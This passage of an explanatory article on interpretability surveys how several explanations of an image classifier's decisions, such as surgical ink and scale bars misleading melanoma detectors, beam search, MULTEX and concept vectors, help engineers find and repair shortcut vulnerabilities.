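# Using several explanations of a neural network's behaviour to find and repair its weaknesses

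## What explanations, concepts and vulnerabilities are

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the billions, until its outputs fit the examples, but nobody writes down the resulting rules. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, try to recover those rules in a form people can read. Engineers use their methods to find and remove weaknesses in a network. But a network can produce the same output for several reasons, and an explanation may show an acceptable reason while missing a harmful one.

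Surgeons mark suspicious moles with gentian violet, a blue-purple ink that can lead a neural network to mistake harmless moles for melanomas. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affects a commercial network approved for medical use in Europe. The network was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink. Without ink, the network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas, a sensitivity of 95.7%, and correctly cleared 90 of the 107 moles, a specificity of 84.1%. With ink, it caught all 23 melanomas but cleared only 49 moles, so specificity fell to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the marked images to the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%.

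### How a classifier arrives at a score

The network in this case is a classifier, meaning it sorts inputs into classes, here melanoma and benign. An image enters as a grid of numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. The activation is high when the input contains the pattern the neuron responds to, which might be an edge, a colour or something as specific as a ruler.

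*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) splits a network *f* into two parts at any layer *l* with *m* neurons. The first part, *a*, turns the image *x* into a list of *m* activations, and the second part, *h*, turns that list into the output, so *f*(*x*) = *h*(*a*(*x*)). An engineer can therefore look for the cause of an output in the image *x* or in the activations *a*(*x*).

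The network produces a raw score, or logit, which a final formula converts into a confidence score between 0 and 1. A threshold then turns the confidence score into a decision. A high confidence score does not guarantee a correct answer, as the inked moles show. The ink raised the scores of both melanomas and moles, and the threshold stopped working. Someone monitoring the network by its AUC, a common summary of accuracy, could miss this failure. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random mole (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). With ink it fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because most melanomas still outscored most moles.

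### From explanation to repair

An explanation here is a statement of what in the input or inside the network produced an output, such as "the ink raised the melanoma score." Whether it is true of the network doesn't depend on how reasonable it sounds. People usually state explanations in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name and that help describe what the network responds to. Examples are "striped" and "blue-whitish veil" (a hazy patch that dermatologists look for in melanoma).

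A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the task. Winkler and colleagues suspected that ink had become a shortcut because it appeared mostly on melanomas in the training images. Pahde and colleagues point out that a scanner's watermark is irrelevant to the diagnosis, whereas a dermatologist's marking has a medical meaning, because it shows that someone was worried about the lesion, but no causal effect on whether the lesion is cancer. Shortcuts also differ in how much of the image they affect. A ruler or a band-aid is confined to one place, while a slight colour shift from a different scanner affects the whole image and can't be removed by cropping.

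A vulnerability is a repeatable condition under which a network gives a wrong or unwanted output. The shortcut is the feature the network relies on, and the vulnerability arises when that feature appears with the wrong class, such as ink beside a harmless mole. The direction of the error matters. Pahde and colleagues describe training data in which band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions. A classifier trained on this data may treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is benign and miss a melanoma next to one, which is worse than a false alarm.

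A vulnerability differs from ordinary unsteadiness in being repeatable. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues repeatedly photographed 385 lesions with the same commercial product, Moleanalyzer-Pro, varying only the zoom and rotation or simply taking another picture. The predicted class changed in 7.5% of cases. Nobody has yet identified a condition that triggers these changes, so there is no obvious thing to fix. On the baseline images, the product reached a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8%. Those are good figures, but the test did not vary ink or rulers, so it doesn't show whether either still causes errors.

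A repair is a change to the data, the training, the activations or the weights that removes a vulnerability and keeps the wanted behaviour. Winkler and colleagues' advice to keep markings out of the images is a sensible precaution but not a repair, because it leaves the network unchanged. A clinic that doesn't follow the advice will still get the false alarms.

### Four kinds of explanation

Most methods for image classifiers produce one of four things.

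- Regions of the input. A heat map colours the pixels that most influenced the score. The heat maps that Winkler and colleagues made tied the extra false alarms to the blue ink.
- Counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that gets a different output. A mole that the network clears on bare skin and flags once there is ink beside it makes a natural pair of this kind, though researchers more often use an image generator to make the change.
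- Concepts. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, turned up the concept "pigmentation" in artificial images of lesions, and the melanoma score rose in all 15 classifiers that they had trained on one large dataset.
- Internal parts of the network. These may be single neurons, groups of neurons, or directions in the activations that stand for one concept (concept vectors). Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found one neuron in a melanoma classifier that responds to scale bars, another that responds to blue band-aids and a third that responds to reddened skin.

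These kinds of explanation overlap. Rahman and colleagues used counterfactual images to support a statement about a concept, and Dreyer and colleagues named their neurons after concepts. The kinds differ somewhat for language models. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) works with highlighted words, which correspond to regions of an image. Sun also works with two forms that image classifiers lack, free-text reasons and the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and concludes that no single form is enough for every task.

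### Convincing and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the network reached its output. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote and attached to a classifier can produce fluent reasons that have no particular connection to the classifier's computation. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a network's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation for it.

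Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot establish faithfulness by reading explanations, however expert they are, because anyone who understood the network well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not establish faithfulness either, they argue. Their example is an imagined system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the sensible-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights show how the classifier reached its answer. Similarly, a dermatologist can judge whether a reason given for classifying a skin lesion is medically sound, but cannot tell by looking whether it is the network's reason.

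Other checks work on the network itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers and compared the heat maps from before and after. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a heat map that hardly changes cannot reflect what it learned. Some popular heat maps fail this test. The problem extends beyond heat maps, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier read the activations of BERT, a language model, with random weights. It could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones with some success, although the untrained model had learned nothing about sentiment. Traces of the input words survive in the activations,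 and a careless analyst could mistake them for evidence that the model understands sentiment.

An explanation can also predict a network's outputs correctly but be wrong about how the network produces them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation predicts the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps match the network's internal mechanism. Suppose that every melanoma in a test set has ink beside it and no mole does. Then "it responds to ink" and "it responds to irregular borders" may predict the same outputs on every image, and only one of them may be right about the mechanism. An engineer needs the right one, because a repair acts on the mechanism. Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something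 out, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees. A reasonable standard for repair work is that acting on the explanation changes the network's behaviour as the explanation predicts.

### Why one output can have several reasons

Even if the heat maps were faithful and the ink did cause the extra false alarms, ink was not the only possible cause. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to images of 130 lesions. Specificity without a scale bar was 87.9%. Four of the six bars cut it to between 0% and 43.9%, and at 0% the network called every harmless mole a melanoma. The other two bars did not reduce it significantly, so even "scale bar" is too broad a name for whatever the network responds to.

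The cropping result from 2019 hints at more. Cropped images did better than images of unmarked skin, 97.2% against 84.1%, although unmarked skin has no ink to remove. Something else around the lesion may have been raising scores as well. (Cropping also makes the lesion fill more of the frame, which could account for some of the gain.)

Findings like these can arise from at least three different situations, which call for different responses. In the first, there is too little evidence to decide between rival explanations, as with the test set where ink and irregular borders always occur together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this underspecification. The network's behaviour may have a single cause that the engineer hasn't yet identified.

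A network's output is overdetermined when several causes are present in the network and each would be enough to produce the output alone. An image can likewise contain several sufficient explanations, each a minimal part of the image that still produces the same output when the network receives nothing else. Overdetermination can mislead an engineer who switches off one pathway to test whether it matters. If another pathway takes over, the output may not change, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the first pathway didn't matter.

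Causes can also add up, so testing them one at a time can miss a vulnerability. Dreyer and colleagues studied the class "ox" in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They generated pictures without oxen that showed an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, which often appear with oxen in the training photographs. When the pictures showed only one of these, their "ox" scores were clearly lower than those of real oxen (AUC above 0.98). When they showed all three, "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes in more than half of the pictures, and the AUC fell to 0.91.

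A network can rely on good and harmful reasons at the same time. Rahman and colleagues summarise an audit of five dermatology classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues. The classifiers responded to pigmentation in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. An explanation that mentioned only pigmentation would have been true but falsely reassuring.

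The choice of explanation method affects which concept appears most important. Rahman and colleagues examined six melanoma classifiers with two methods, neither of which gave a complete explanation. When they related the classifiers' scores on real images to the concepts in those images, blood-vessel structures had the strongest association in all six. When they changed one concept at a time in generated images, pigmentation raised the logit by 2.77 on average, enough to lift a confidence score from 0.5 to 0.94, while blood vessels raised it by only 0.29. Part of the disagreement arose because the generator altered other concepts whenever it added vessels, which masked some of the response.

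An engineer with only one explanation can easily repair the wrong thing. A manufacturer who had read only the 2019 study might have removed every inked image from the training data, confirmed that ink no longer affected the classifier's predictions, and shipped a product that still failed on images with scale bars. A correct explanation can also lead to a weak repair if it covers only part of the mechanism. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one late layer of their melanoma classifier, the ones they had linked to rulers, band-aids, red skin and other irrelevant features. Accuracy on clean images improved a little, but adding a red tint to the images still lowered accuracy on the non-melanoma class by more than 20%. Retraining the network on altered data greatly reduced this sensitivity. Most likely, the remaining neurons carried enough of the same information to preserve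 the old behaviour, although the experiment does not prove it.

The more explanations an engineer considers, the more likely it is that one fits the data by luck. In the same way, an fMRI analysis that ran thousands of statistical tests without correcting for their number found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Collecting more explanations therefore helps only if someone then tests them.

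### The order of the work

The engineer first gathers several explanations of the network's outputs and chooses the concepts to state them in. Domain experts read the explanations and identify reasons the network shouldn't use for the task. Tests then show which explanations are true, and the engineer uses the true and harmful ones to create inputs that make the network fail. The engineer then repairs the network and checks that the repair holds. Pahde and colleagues use a shorter version, Reveal2Revise, with four steps: find the bias, model it inside the network, revise the network and evaluate it again. They repeat the steps because the evaluation may reveal another shortcut.

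## Finding several sufficient explanations of one decision

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a tennis player as four patches. Patch A shows the head of the racket, B its handle, C the player's shorts and D the court. The classifier outputs "racket" whenever A and B are both visible, and also whenever C is visible. Either condition is enough to produce that output on this photograph, but only the first is a good reason for it.

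A common way to explain an output is to hide one patch at a time and measure how far the score falls. Here that method gives every patch an importance of zero, although three of the four matter. When A or B is hidden, the network still answers "racket" because of the shorts, and when C is hidden, it still does so because of the racket.

Trying every combination works better. Four patches have only 16 subsets, and the minimal ones that still produce "racket" are {A, B} and {C}. These are the two sufficient explanations for this photograph. An engineer can also look for the minimal sets of patches that change the label when hidden. These are {A, C} and {B, C}, because at least one patch from each explanation must be hidden.

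Shapley values, which the tool SHAP computes, divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Suppose the patches appear one by one in random order. A patch's Shapley value is the chance that its arrival changes the output to "racket". C changes the output unless A and B have both arrived before it, which happens in a third of orders, so C gets 2/3. A changes it only if B is already there and C isn't, which happens in a sixth of orders, so A gets 1/6, and so does B. D gets nothing. These values rightly rank the shorts highest, but they don't show that A and B work only as a pair, or that the racket would have been enough without the shorts.

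Real networks can have more than one sufficient explanation for a decision. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes a photograph of a school bus that a network could classify confidently from a small part of the image. When Li's group removed that part, the network was still confident. Cases like this led the group to search for several explanations per image.

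### A definition with a threshold

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, made the idea precise. Let *p*(*x*) be the network's confidence in the label it gives the whole image *x*, and let *p*(*N*) be its confidence in that same label when only the patches in the set *N* are visible. Then *N* is a sufficient explanation if

- *p*(*N*) ≥ 0.9 × *p*(*x*), and
- *p*(*n*) < 0.9 × *p*(*x*) for every smaller set *n* inside *N*.

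A set of patches counts as an explanation if showing only those patches gives the network at least 90% of its confidence on the whole image, and no smaller selection from the set does so. If the network is 80% confident on the whole image, for example, the patches must reach 72%. The second condition excludes unnecessary patches, but it doesn't require the fewest patches overall. {A, B} counts as an explanation even though {C} is a smaller one. The choice of 90% matters a great deal.

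### Beam search on a grid

Shitole and colleagues divide each image into a grid of 7 × 7 patches. That gives 2⁴⁹ subsets, or about 563 trillion, so nobody can try them all. They use beam search, which builds up a fixed number of promising sets in parallel. With a beam of 15, the widest they tried, it works like this:

1. Compute a heat map of the image and average it over each patch.
2. Start 15 sets, each containing one of the 15 highest-ranked patches.
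3. Extend each set by one patch in 15 different ways, using the 15 highest-ranked patches that it lacks. This gives 225 candidates.
4. Run the network on every candidate and keep the 15 with the highest confidence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sets pass the 90% threshold.

Many of the resulting sets are near-copies of each other, so a last step keeps only those that share few or no patches.

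For VGG, an older network design, the search found an explanation of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, for roughly 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Choosing patches with Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method, gave explanations this small for only about 50%.

Step 1 is the weak point when looking for hidden reasons. The search uses the heat map's ranking to choose which patches to try, so patches near the bottom can rarely enter a small set. If the heat map doesn't highlight the shorts, beam search may well miss them.

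### MULTEX

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MULTEX, a four-stage tool that doesn't use a fixed grid and needs only the network's outputs.

The first is a ranking of pixels by causal responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest group of pixels that includes it and can change the output, but only if every pixel in the group is changed. In the four-patch example, A, B and C each have a responsibility of 1/2, because changing the label requires changing two patches, and D has a responsibility of 0. Calculating exact values for a real image takes too much computation, so MULTEX approximates them. It cuts the image into large random pieces, tests which pieces matter, subdivides those and discards the rest. It repeats this with different random cuts and combines the results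 into a map.

MULTEX then uses a searchlight, which reveals a small circle of the image at a random position and masks everything else. If the network still gives the original label, the circle contains an explanation. If not, MULTEX enlarges the circle a few times, and if that fails, it shrinks the circle again and moves it towards pixels of higher responsibility. The search deliberately settles on local peaks of responsibility, rather than looking for the single highest peak as most searches of this type do, because each local peak may be a separate explanation.

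A circle usually contains more pixels than the network needs to produce the label. The third stage therefore starts from a fully masked image and adds pixels from inside the circle, most responsible first, until the network produces the original label again. In the final stage, MULTEX compares the explanations in pairs and keeps the largest collection in which no two overlap by more than the user allows.

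Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that the circles make it harder to find an explanation whose pieces lie far apart. In a preliminary test, however, MULTEX found a two-piece explanation for a partly hidden bus.

### Why no search finds them all

The number of explanations can be enormous. Because no explanation may contain another, Sperner's theorem from combinatorics limits the number for *n* patches to the number of ways to choose half of them. This limit is 6 for four patches and about 63 trillion for 49. Chockler and colleagues show that it can be reached, using a classifier that outputs "yes" when at least half of an image is green. On an all-green image, every set of half the patches is an explanation.

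Even checking one candidate is hard. A single run of the network shows whether a set is sufficient, but showing that every patch in it is needed means ruling out every smaller set inside it, and a set of 20 patches has more than a million subsets. Chockler and colleagues prove that finding a second explanation is no easier than finding the first. They class the problem as DP-complete, while Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, class it as co-NP-complete. Either way, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. All practical tools therefore approximate, and an engineer who has found three explanations can't conclude that there are no others.

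### How many explanations images have

Chockler and colleagues ran both methods on 3,923 ImageNet images and allowed no overlap between explanations. The table shows the share of images with more than one explanation, calculated from their counts. ResNet50 is a widely used convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network with design features taken from transformers.

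| Network | Beam search, 90% threshold | MULTEX, 90% threshold | MULTEX, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ViT | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| ConvNeXt | 28% | 13% | 98% |

At the 90% threshold, MULTEX finds more explanations than beam search on ResNet50 but fewer on the other two networks, although Chockler and colleagues present it as the method that finds more. MULTEX's explanations are smaller (on ResNet50, about 8% of the image against 14% for beam search) but take longer to compute (15 seconds per image against 10).

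The jump in the last column comes from different definitions of an explanation. Shitole and colleagues require the visible patches to keep most of the original confidence. Chockler and colleagues require the original label to still rank first among the network's 1,000 classes, however low its confidence. Under the confidence rule, a region can count as an explanation for "dog" while the network ranks another class higher. This is rare at a 90% threshold, where 94% of beam search's explanations on ResNet50 were for the top label. With the threshold close to zero, beam search found more than one explanation for 87% of images, but only 2% of its explanations were for the top label, which makes the count meaningless.

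The top-label rule allows very weak evidence. In Kelly and Chockler's example, ResNet50 recognises a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but a tiny group of pixels keeps the label "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.04. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses the same rule, also warns that some sufficient sets have very low confidence. It is sensible for an engineer to require both the top label and a minimum confidence, and to report the minimum. MULTEX allows this, and the 90% column in the table uses such a minimum.

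Two of Shitole and colleagues' tables are hard to reconcile. One gives a mean of 1.87 non-overlapping explanations per image for the widest beam, with two as the most common number. In the other, 79% of images have exactly one, 15% have two and very few have more, which implies a mean of about 1.2. The percentages are the better guide. They put the share of images with more than one explanation at 18%, and Chockler and colleagues found 17% when they ran beam search on VGG19. Li later reported a share of about 30% when explanations may share one patch, close to the 31% that the percentages give.

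The type of network also matters. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) ran beam search on 13 networks and 5,000 images and found an average of between 7 and 13 explanations per image. This is far more than in the table because their explanations may overlap. They also removed patches from each explanation one at a time and counted the partial sets that kept at least half of the original confidence. ResNet50 had about 300 of these per image, ConvNeXt more than 5,000 and the transformer Swin-T more than 7,000.

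Jiang and colleagues call networks like ResNet50 disjunctive because they work like a logical OR. Any one of several small groups of patches is enough for a confident answer, but an incomplete group produces little confidence. ConvNeXt and most transformers are more compositional. They add up evidence from many places, so losing a patch removes only some of their confidence. This fits ConvNeXt's rise from 13% to 98% in the table, since many small regions can put the right label first without coming near 90% of the original confidence. The researchers were surprised to find that the main cause of the difference was normalisation, the way a network rescales its activations between layers, and that the choice between convolution and attention mattered less.

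### The tennis player's shorts

The four-patch example has a real counterpart in ResNet50, which labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". MULTEX found three separate explanations for this label. Two overlap the racket, and each gives a confidence of about 0.23. The third, a piece of the player's shorts, gives 0.25.

The difference between 0.23 and 0.25 is small and may mean nothing. It matters more that the shorts alone are enough for the label "racket", which a user who stopped at the first or second explanation would have missed. Photographs of rackets usually contain players, so the network probably learned this shortcut in training. To establish a vulnerability, an engineer would need more than one photograph, showing that the network regularly labels players without rackets as "racket".

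Li describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Its heat maps were sometimes centred on a printed character in the corner of the image. When Li's group gave the network an image with only the character and a blurred chest, it still output COVID-19. Removing such characters from the data significantly improved the network's performance on new images. In this case a detailed heat map was enough to find the problem, although Grad-CAM, which is much coarser, had highlighted only the chest.

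### Showing several explanations to people

Shitole and colleagues arrange the explanations in a structured attention graph, because a list does not show which of their parts matter most. The top level has up to three explanations that overlap as little as possible. The levels below show versions of each explanation with one patch removed, then two, and so on, with the network's confidence beside each version. Branches stop once the confidence falls below 40%.

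One of their graphs shows why VGG labelled a picture of a seashore "shopping cart". A fence on the coast looks like a cart, and its reflection in the water strengthens the resemblance. VGG's confidence in that label was over 83% with both visible and 52% with only the fence. The reflection alone was not enough.

Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 100 students. In the main comparison, 60 of them answered ten questions each. For each question, students saw an image and two partly covered versions of it, and predicted which version the network would more confidently give the original label. Students with the graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers, while those with heat maps averaged 5.4 or 5.3, depending on the type of heat map. Guessing would average 5. Only the graph users were less confident when they were wrong.

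The remaining 40 students used cut-down versions. Scores fell significantly when the researchers removed either the graph or the highlighting of parts relevant to an answer. Li adds that an earlier design without good highlighting had not helped, although people spent 140% more time on it than with no explanation. People still took about 70% longer with the final version than with heat maps.

This is good evidence that people can use several explanations, but the test suited the graphs, which show partly covered images with their scores, because the questions were also about partly covered images. The participants were engineering students working on ten pictures. Nobody asked them to spot a bad reason such as the shorts, which is a harder task and the one an engineer cares about.

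### The objection that masked images are unnatural

All these methods hide most of an image. A convolutional network can't process an image with holes, so the researcher has to fill the hidden area, usually with black or a blur. Such pictures are rare in the network's training data, so its output may be a reaction to the filling.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues found that blacking out patches of ImageNet photographs pushed ResNet-50's outputs towards a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". Labels changed quickly even when they removed the least important patches first. With a quarter of the image hidden, most outputs had little to do with the picture. They also tried eight fill colours with LIME, a popular tool that scores image regions by hiding them. The regions it picked with different colours agreed hardly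 more than random choices would.

The same problem occurs with medical images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly found a brain tumour in a scan. Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the output to "healthy", although the tumour was still clearly visible.

Masking should usually hide sufficient explanations, because a region that would be enough against a natural background fails when the black area pulls the output towards "maze". Shitole and colleagues found that blurring the hidden area instead of blacking it out let them explain more images with the same number of patches, which fits this account. But masking can also make fragments look sufficient when they aren't. If black areas push the output towards "healthy", almost any fragment of a healthy scan will seem to be enough. A simple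 check is to run the network on a fully masked image. If it already gives the label in question, the label can't be attributed to the visible pixels.

There are several remedies, each with a cost.

- Vision transformers process an image as separate pieces called tokens, so a researcher can delete the tokens for the hidden area and fill in nothing. Jain and colleagues found that this largely removes the problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples where transformers still classify such images correctly and ResNet-50 does not. The remedy is no use to someone who has to repair a convolutional network.
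- Retraining the network on images with half of their patches hidden also helps. But the retrained copy is a different network, and its reasons may not be those of the original.
- Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and fit a simple linear correction to its outputs, so that the label for a masked image matches the label for the full one. On medical data this did as well as costlier methods or better.

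The best reply to the objection comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and kept only the 5% of pixels in each image that a trained network relied on most. Four people classified 19% of such images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The researchers then trained new networks only on these fragments, so unfamiliarity with masked images could not explain the results. One type of network reached 92.5% accuracy on fragments of test images, the same as on full images, but only 50% with a random 5% of pixels.

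So the fragments contain real patterns that predict the label, even though they look meaningless. However, the original network determined which pixels were kept, so their positions alone may reveal part of its prediction.

On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues found sufficient sets that are easier to interpret. For one pizza, the network needed mainly the shape of the plate and the table around it, and for one giant panda the set included bamboo. Sets found for one network do not carry over to others. One network classified such fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network with the same design and training data reached only 25.8% on them. An engineer who retrains a network as part of a repair must therefore run the search again.

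The objection is fairly weak in the tennis case. The classes that Jain and colleagues saw ResNet-50 drift towards do not include rackets, so the masking probably didn't produce the label. It could still have helped, for instance if the outline of the visible patch resembled a racket. Placing the shorts on many ordinary backgrounds would settle whether it did.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete

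Kelly and Chockler build that kind of test into their definitions. They let the researcher fill the hidden area with anything, including another photograph, and call an explanation multi-context if the network gives the same label under every filling in a chosen collection. If the collection covers every possible input, this becomes the definition logicians use for explanations of simple classifiers. That definition is far too strict to compute for a large image network. In practice, Kelly and Chockler used a constant filling and different partial maskings of the same image.

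They also define a necessary explanation as a smallest set of pixels whose removal changes the label. In the four-patch example, these are {A, C} and {B, C}. The name is slightly misleading, because neither A nor B is necessary alone. A complete explanation is a smallest set that is both sufficient and necessary. {A, C} is complete, whereas {C} is only sufficient, because removing it doesn't change the label.

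In the four-patch example, every sufficient explanation shares a patch with every necessary one. Kelly and Chockler prove that this always holds for monotonic classifiers, meaning that once part of an image gives the label, revealing more never changes it. Image networks are not monotonic. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 recognises a ladybug from a small group of pixels. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt, and revealing the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug".

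In a non-monotonic network, hiding a region of an image can change the label even when the rest of the image still contains a sufficient explanation. An engineer who tests explanations by hiding regions therefore can't conclude from a changed label that the hidden region was the only reason for the decision. However, hiding at least one pixel from every sufficient explanation must change the label, because any remaining pixels that kept the label would contain another sufficient explanation. This requires the full list of sufficient explanations, which no practical search can guarantee to find.

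Complete explanations are much larger than sufficient ones. With the researchers' own tool, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image. Sets that were complete and reproduced the network's original confidence averaged about 53%, and the washbasin image needed 82%. A smaller complete set for that image gave a confidence of 0.76, compared with 0.6 for the whole image, so some of the remaining pixels lowered the network's confidence in the label.

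The label a network gives after a complete explanation is removed can also be informative. When Kelly and Chockler masked the muzzle of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 changed its answer to "guenon", another monkey. The network evidently used the muzzle to identify the species, while the rest of the picture was enough for "monkey". *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the definitions of sufficient and complete explanations to medical images.

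### From patches to named parts

Whichever definition an engineer chooses, each explanation is a set of pixels in one image. A thousand images may yield several thousand such sets, too many for anyone to read. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, reduce them to a short list of rules. They label parts such as "head", "wing" or "beak" by hand in a small number of images, then use the network's activations to transfer the labels to similar images. In one test on 158 classes, 84% of the transferred labels were correct. They then use beam search to find several explanations for each image and convert each explanation into a list of parts, such as {head, wing, beak}. A greedy algorithm picks the list that covers the most images, then the one that covers the most of the remaining images, and so on.

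The output is a set of alternatives for a whole class, in the same form as "(A and B) or C", but the alternatives can only include parts that someone has labelled. When Rathore and Tadepalli extended the rules to spatial relations, such as "head above body", they left out relations involving the background, which they did not find meaningful, and the rules then covered fewer images. That may be a fair choice for explaining how a network recognises a bird, but the background is one of the first places to look when searching for shortcuts.

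## Choosing the concepts to explain a network with

Every explanation stated in concepts can use only those on a given list, called the concept set, so it has the same limit as Rathore and Tadepalli's rules. If "ink" isn't on the list, ink won't appear in the explanation, no matter how much the network relies on it.

### Where concept sets come from

Engineers have four main sources to choose from.

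| Source | Main cost | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists written by domain experts | Specialists' time for labelling examples | Whether the network uses accepted signs, and uses them correctly | Artefacts that play no part in the experts' own reasoning |
| Labels in an existing dataset | Little, if a suitable dataset exists | Everyday objects, parts, colours and textures | Anything the dataset's makers didn't label |
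| Lists written by a language model | Little to write, but each concept still needs example images | Features that people have written about | Local oddities, such as the colour cast of one clinic's camera |
| Concepts discovered in the activations | Computing time, and people's time for inspecting and naming the results | Features that nobody thought of listing | Features that the method fails to separate or that nobody recognises |

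Dermatologists have a seven-point checklist of signs that suggest melanoma, including an atypical pigment network (an uneven mesh of pigmented lines), irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, used 823 images of moles and melanomas from a collection labelled for this checklist. Only 182 of them show a blue-whitish veil, as do only 36 of the 200 images in a second collection. Doctors also disagree about which signs a lesion shows, and the researchers expect that consistent labels would take specialists an enormous amount of time. The checklist doesn't cover ink, rulers or lighting, so even perfect labels would not help with these.

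Using existing labels saves the expense of making new ones. The usual choice for everyday photographs is Broden, which combines four datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 concepts.

In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) compared concepts from the language model GPT-4 with concepts from a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories. People found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand, but rated human-written concepts higher still. The paper also warns that the lists of common English words some tools use are too coarse for fields such as medical diagnosis. An engineer who asks a language model for the signs of melanoma will probably get the textbook ones. The engineer can also ask for likely artefacts, and the model should then suggest ink and rulers, because researchers have written about both.

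Discovery methods start from the network's activations instead of a list of concepts. One of the earliest, ACE, cuts images into regions and clusters the regions that produce similar activations. Matrix factorisation puts the activations of *n* images on *m* neurons into a table and approximates it by the product of two smaller tables. One has *k* rows of *m* numbers, and each row is a direction in the activations. The other records how strongly each image contains each direction. Sparse autoencoders learn many more directions.

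Pahde and colleagues point out that someone has to inspect the discovered directions to work out what they represent, and that none of them is guaranteed to match the artefact the engineer is looking for. According to Lucieri and colleagues, clustering regions is a poor fit for skin lesions because several signs often occupy the same patch of skin. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, similarly report that in networks built to base their predictions on concepts, discovered concepts scale better than human labels but have no names and offer less control and trust.

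### Fitting a concept vector

A named concept has to be linked to something inside the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method. The engineer collects a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images, runs both through the network as far as one layer, and records the activations *a*(*x*). The engineer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the images with the concept. This can work with very few examples. Kim and colleagues used 30 search-engine images per concept to show that a network's "dumbbell" class depended on arms, which often hold the dumbbells in photographs.

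Linear classifiers can pick out colours throughout a network, but they pick out objects and people more accurately in the later layers.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found a flaw in this recipe. A direction that separates two groups well need not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations. A layer with two neurons is enough to see why. Suppose a band-aid adds 1 to the first neuron and nothing to the second, while the brightness of the photograph, *d*, adds the same amount to both:

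- with a band-aid, the activations are (1 + *d*, *d*)
- without one, they are (*d*, *d*).

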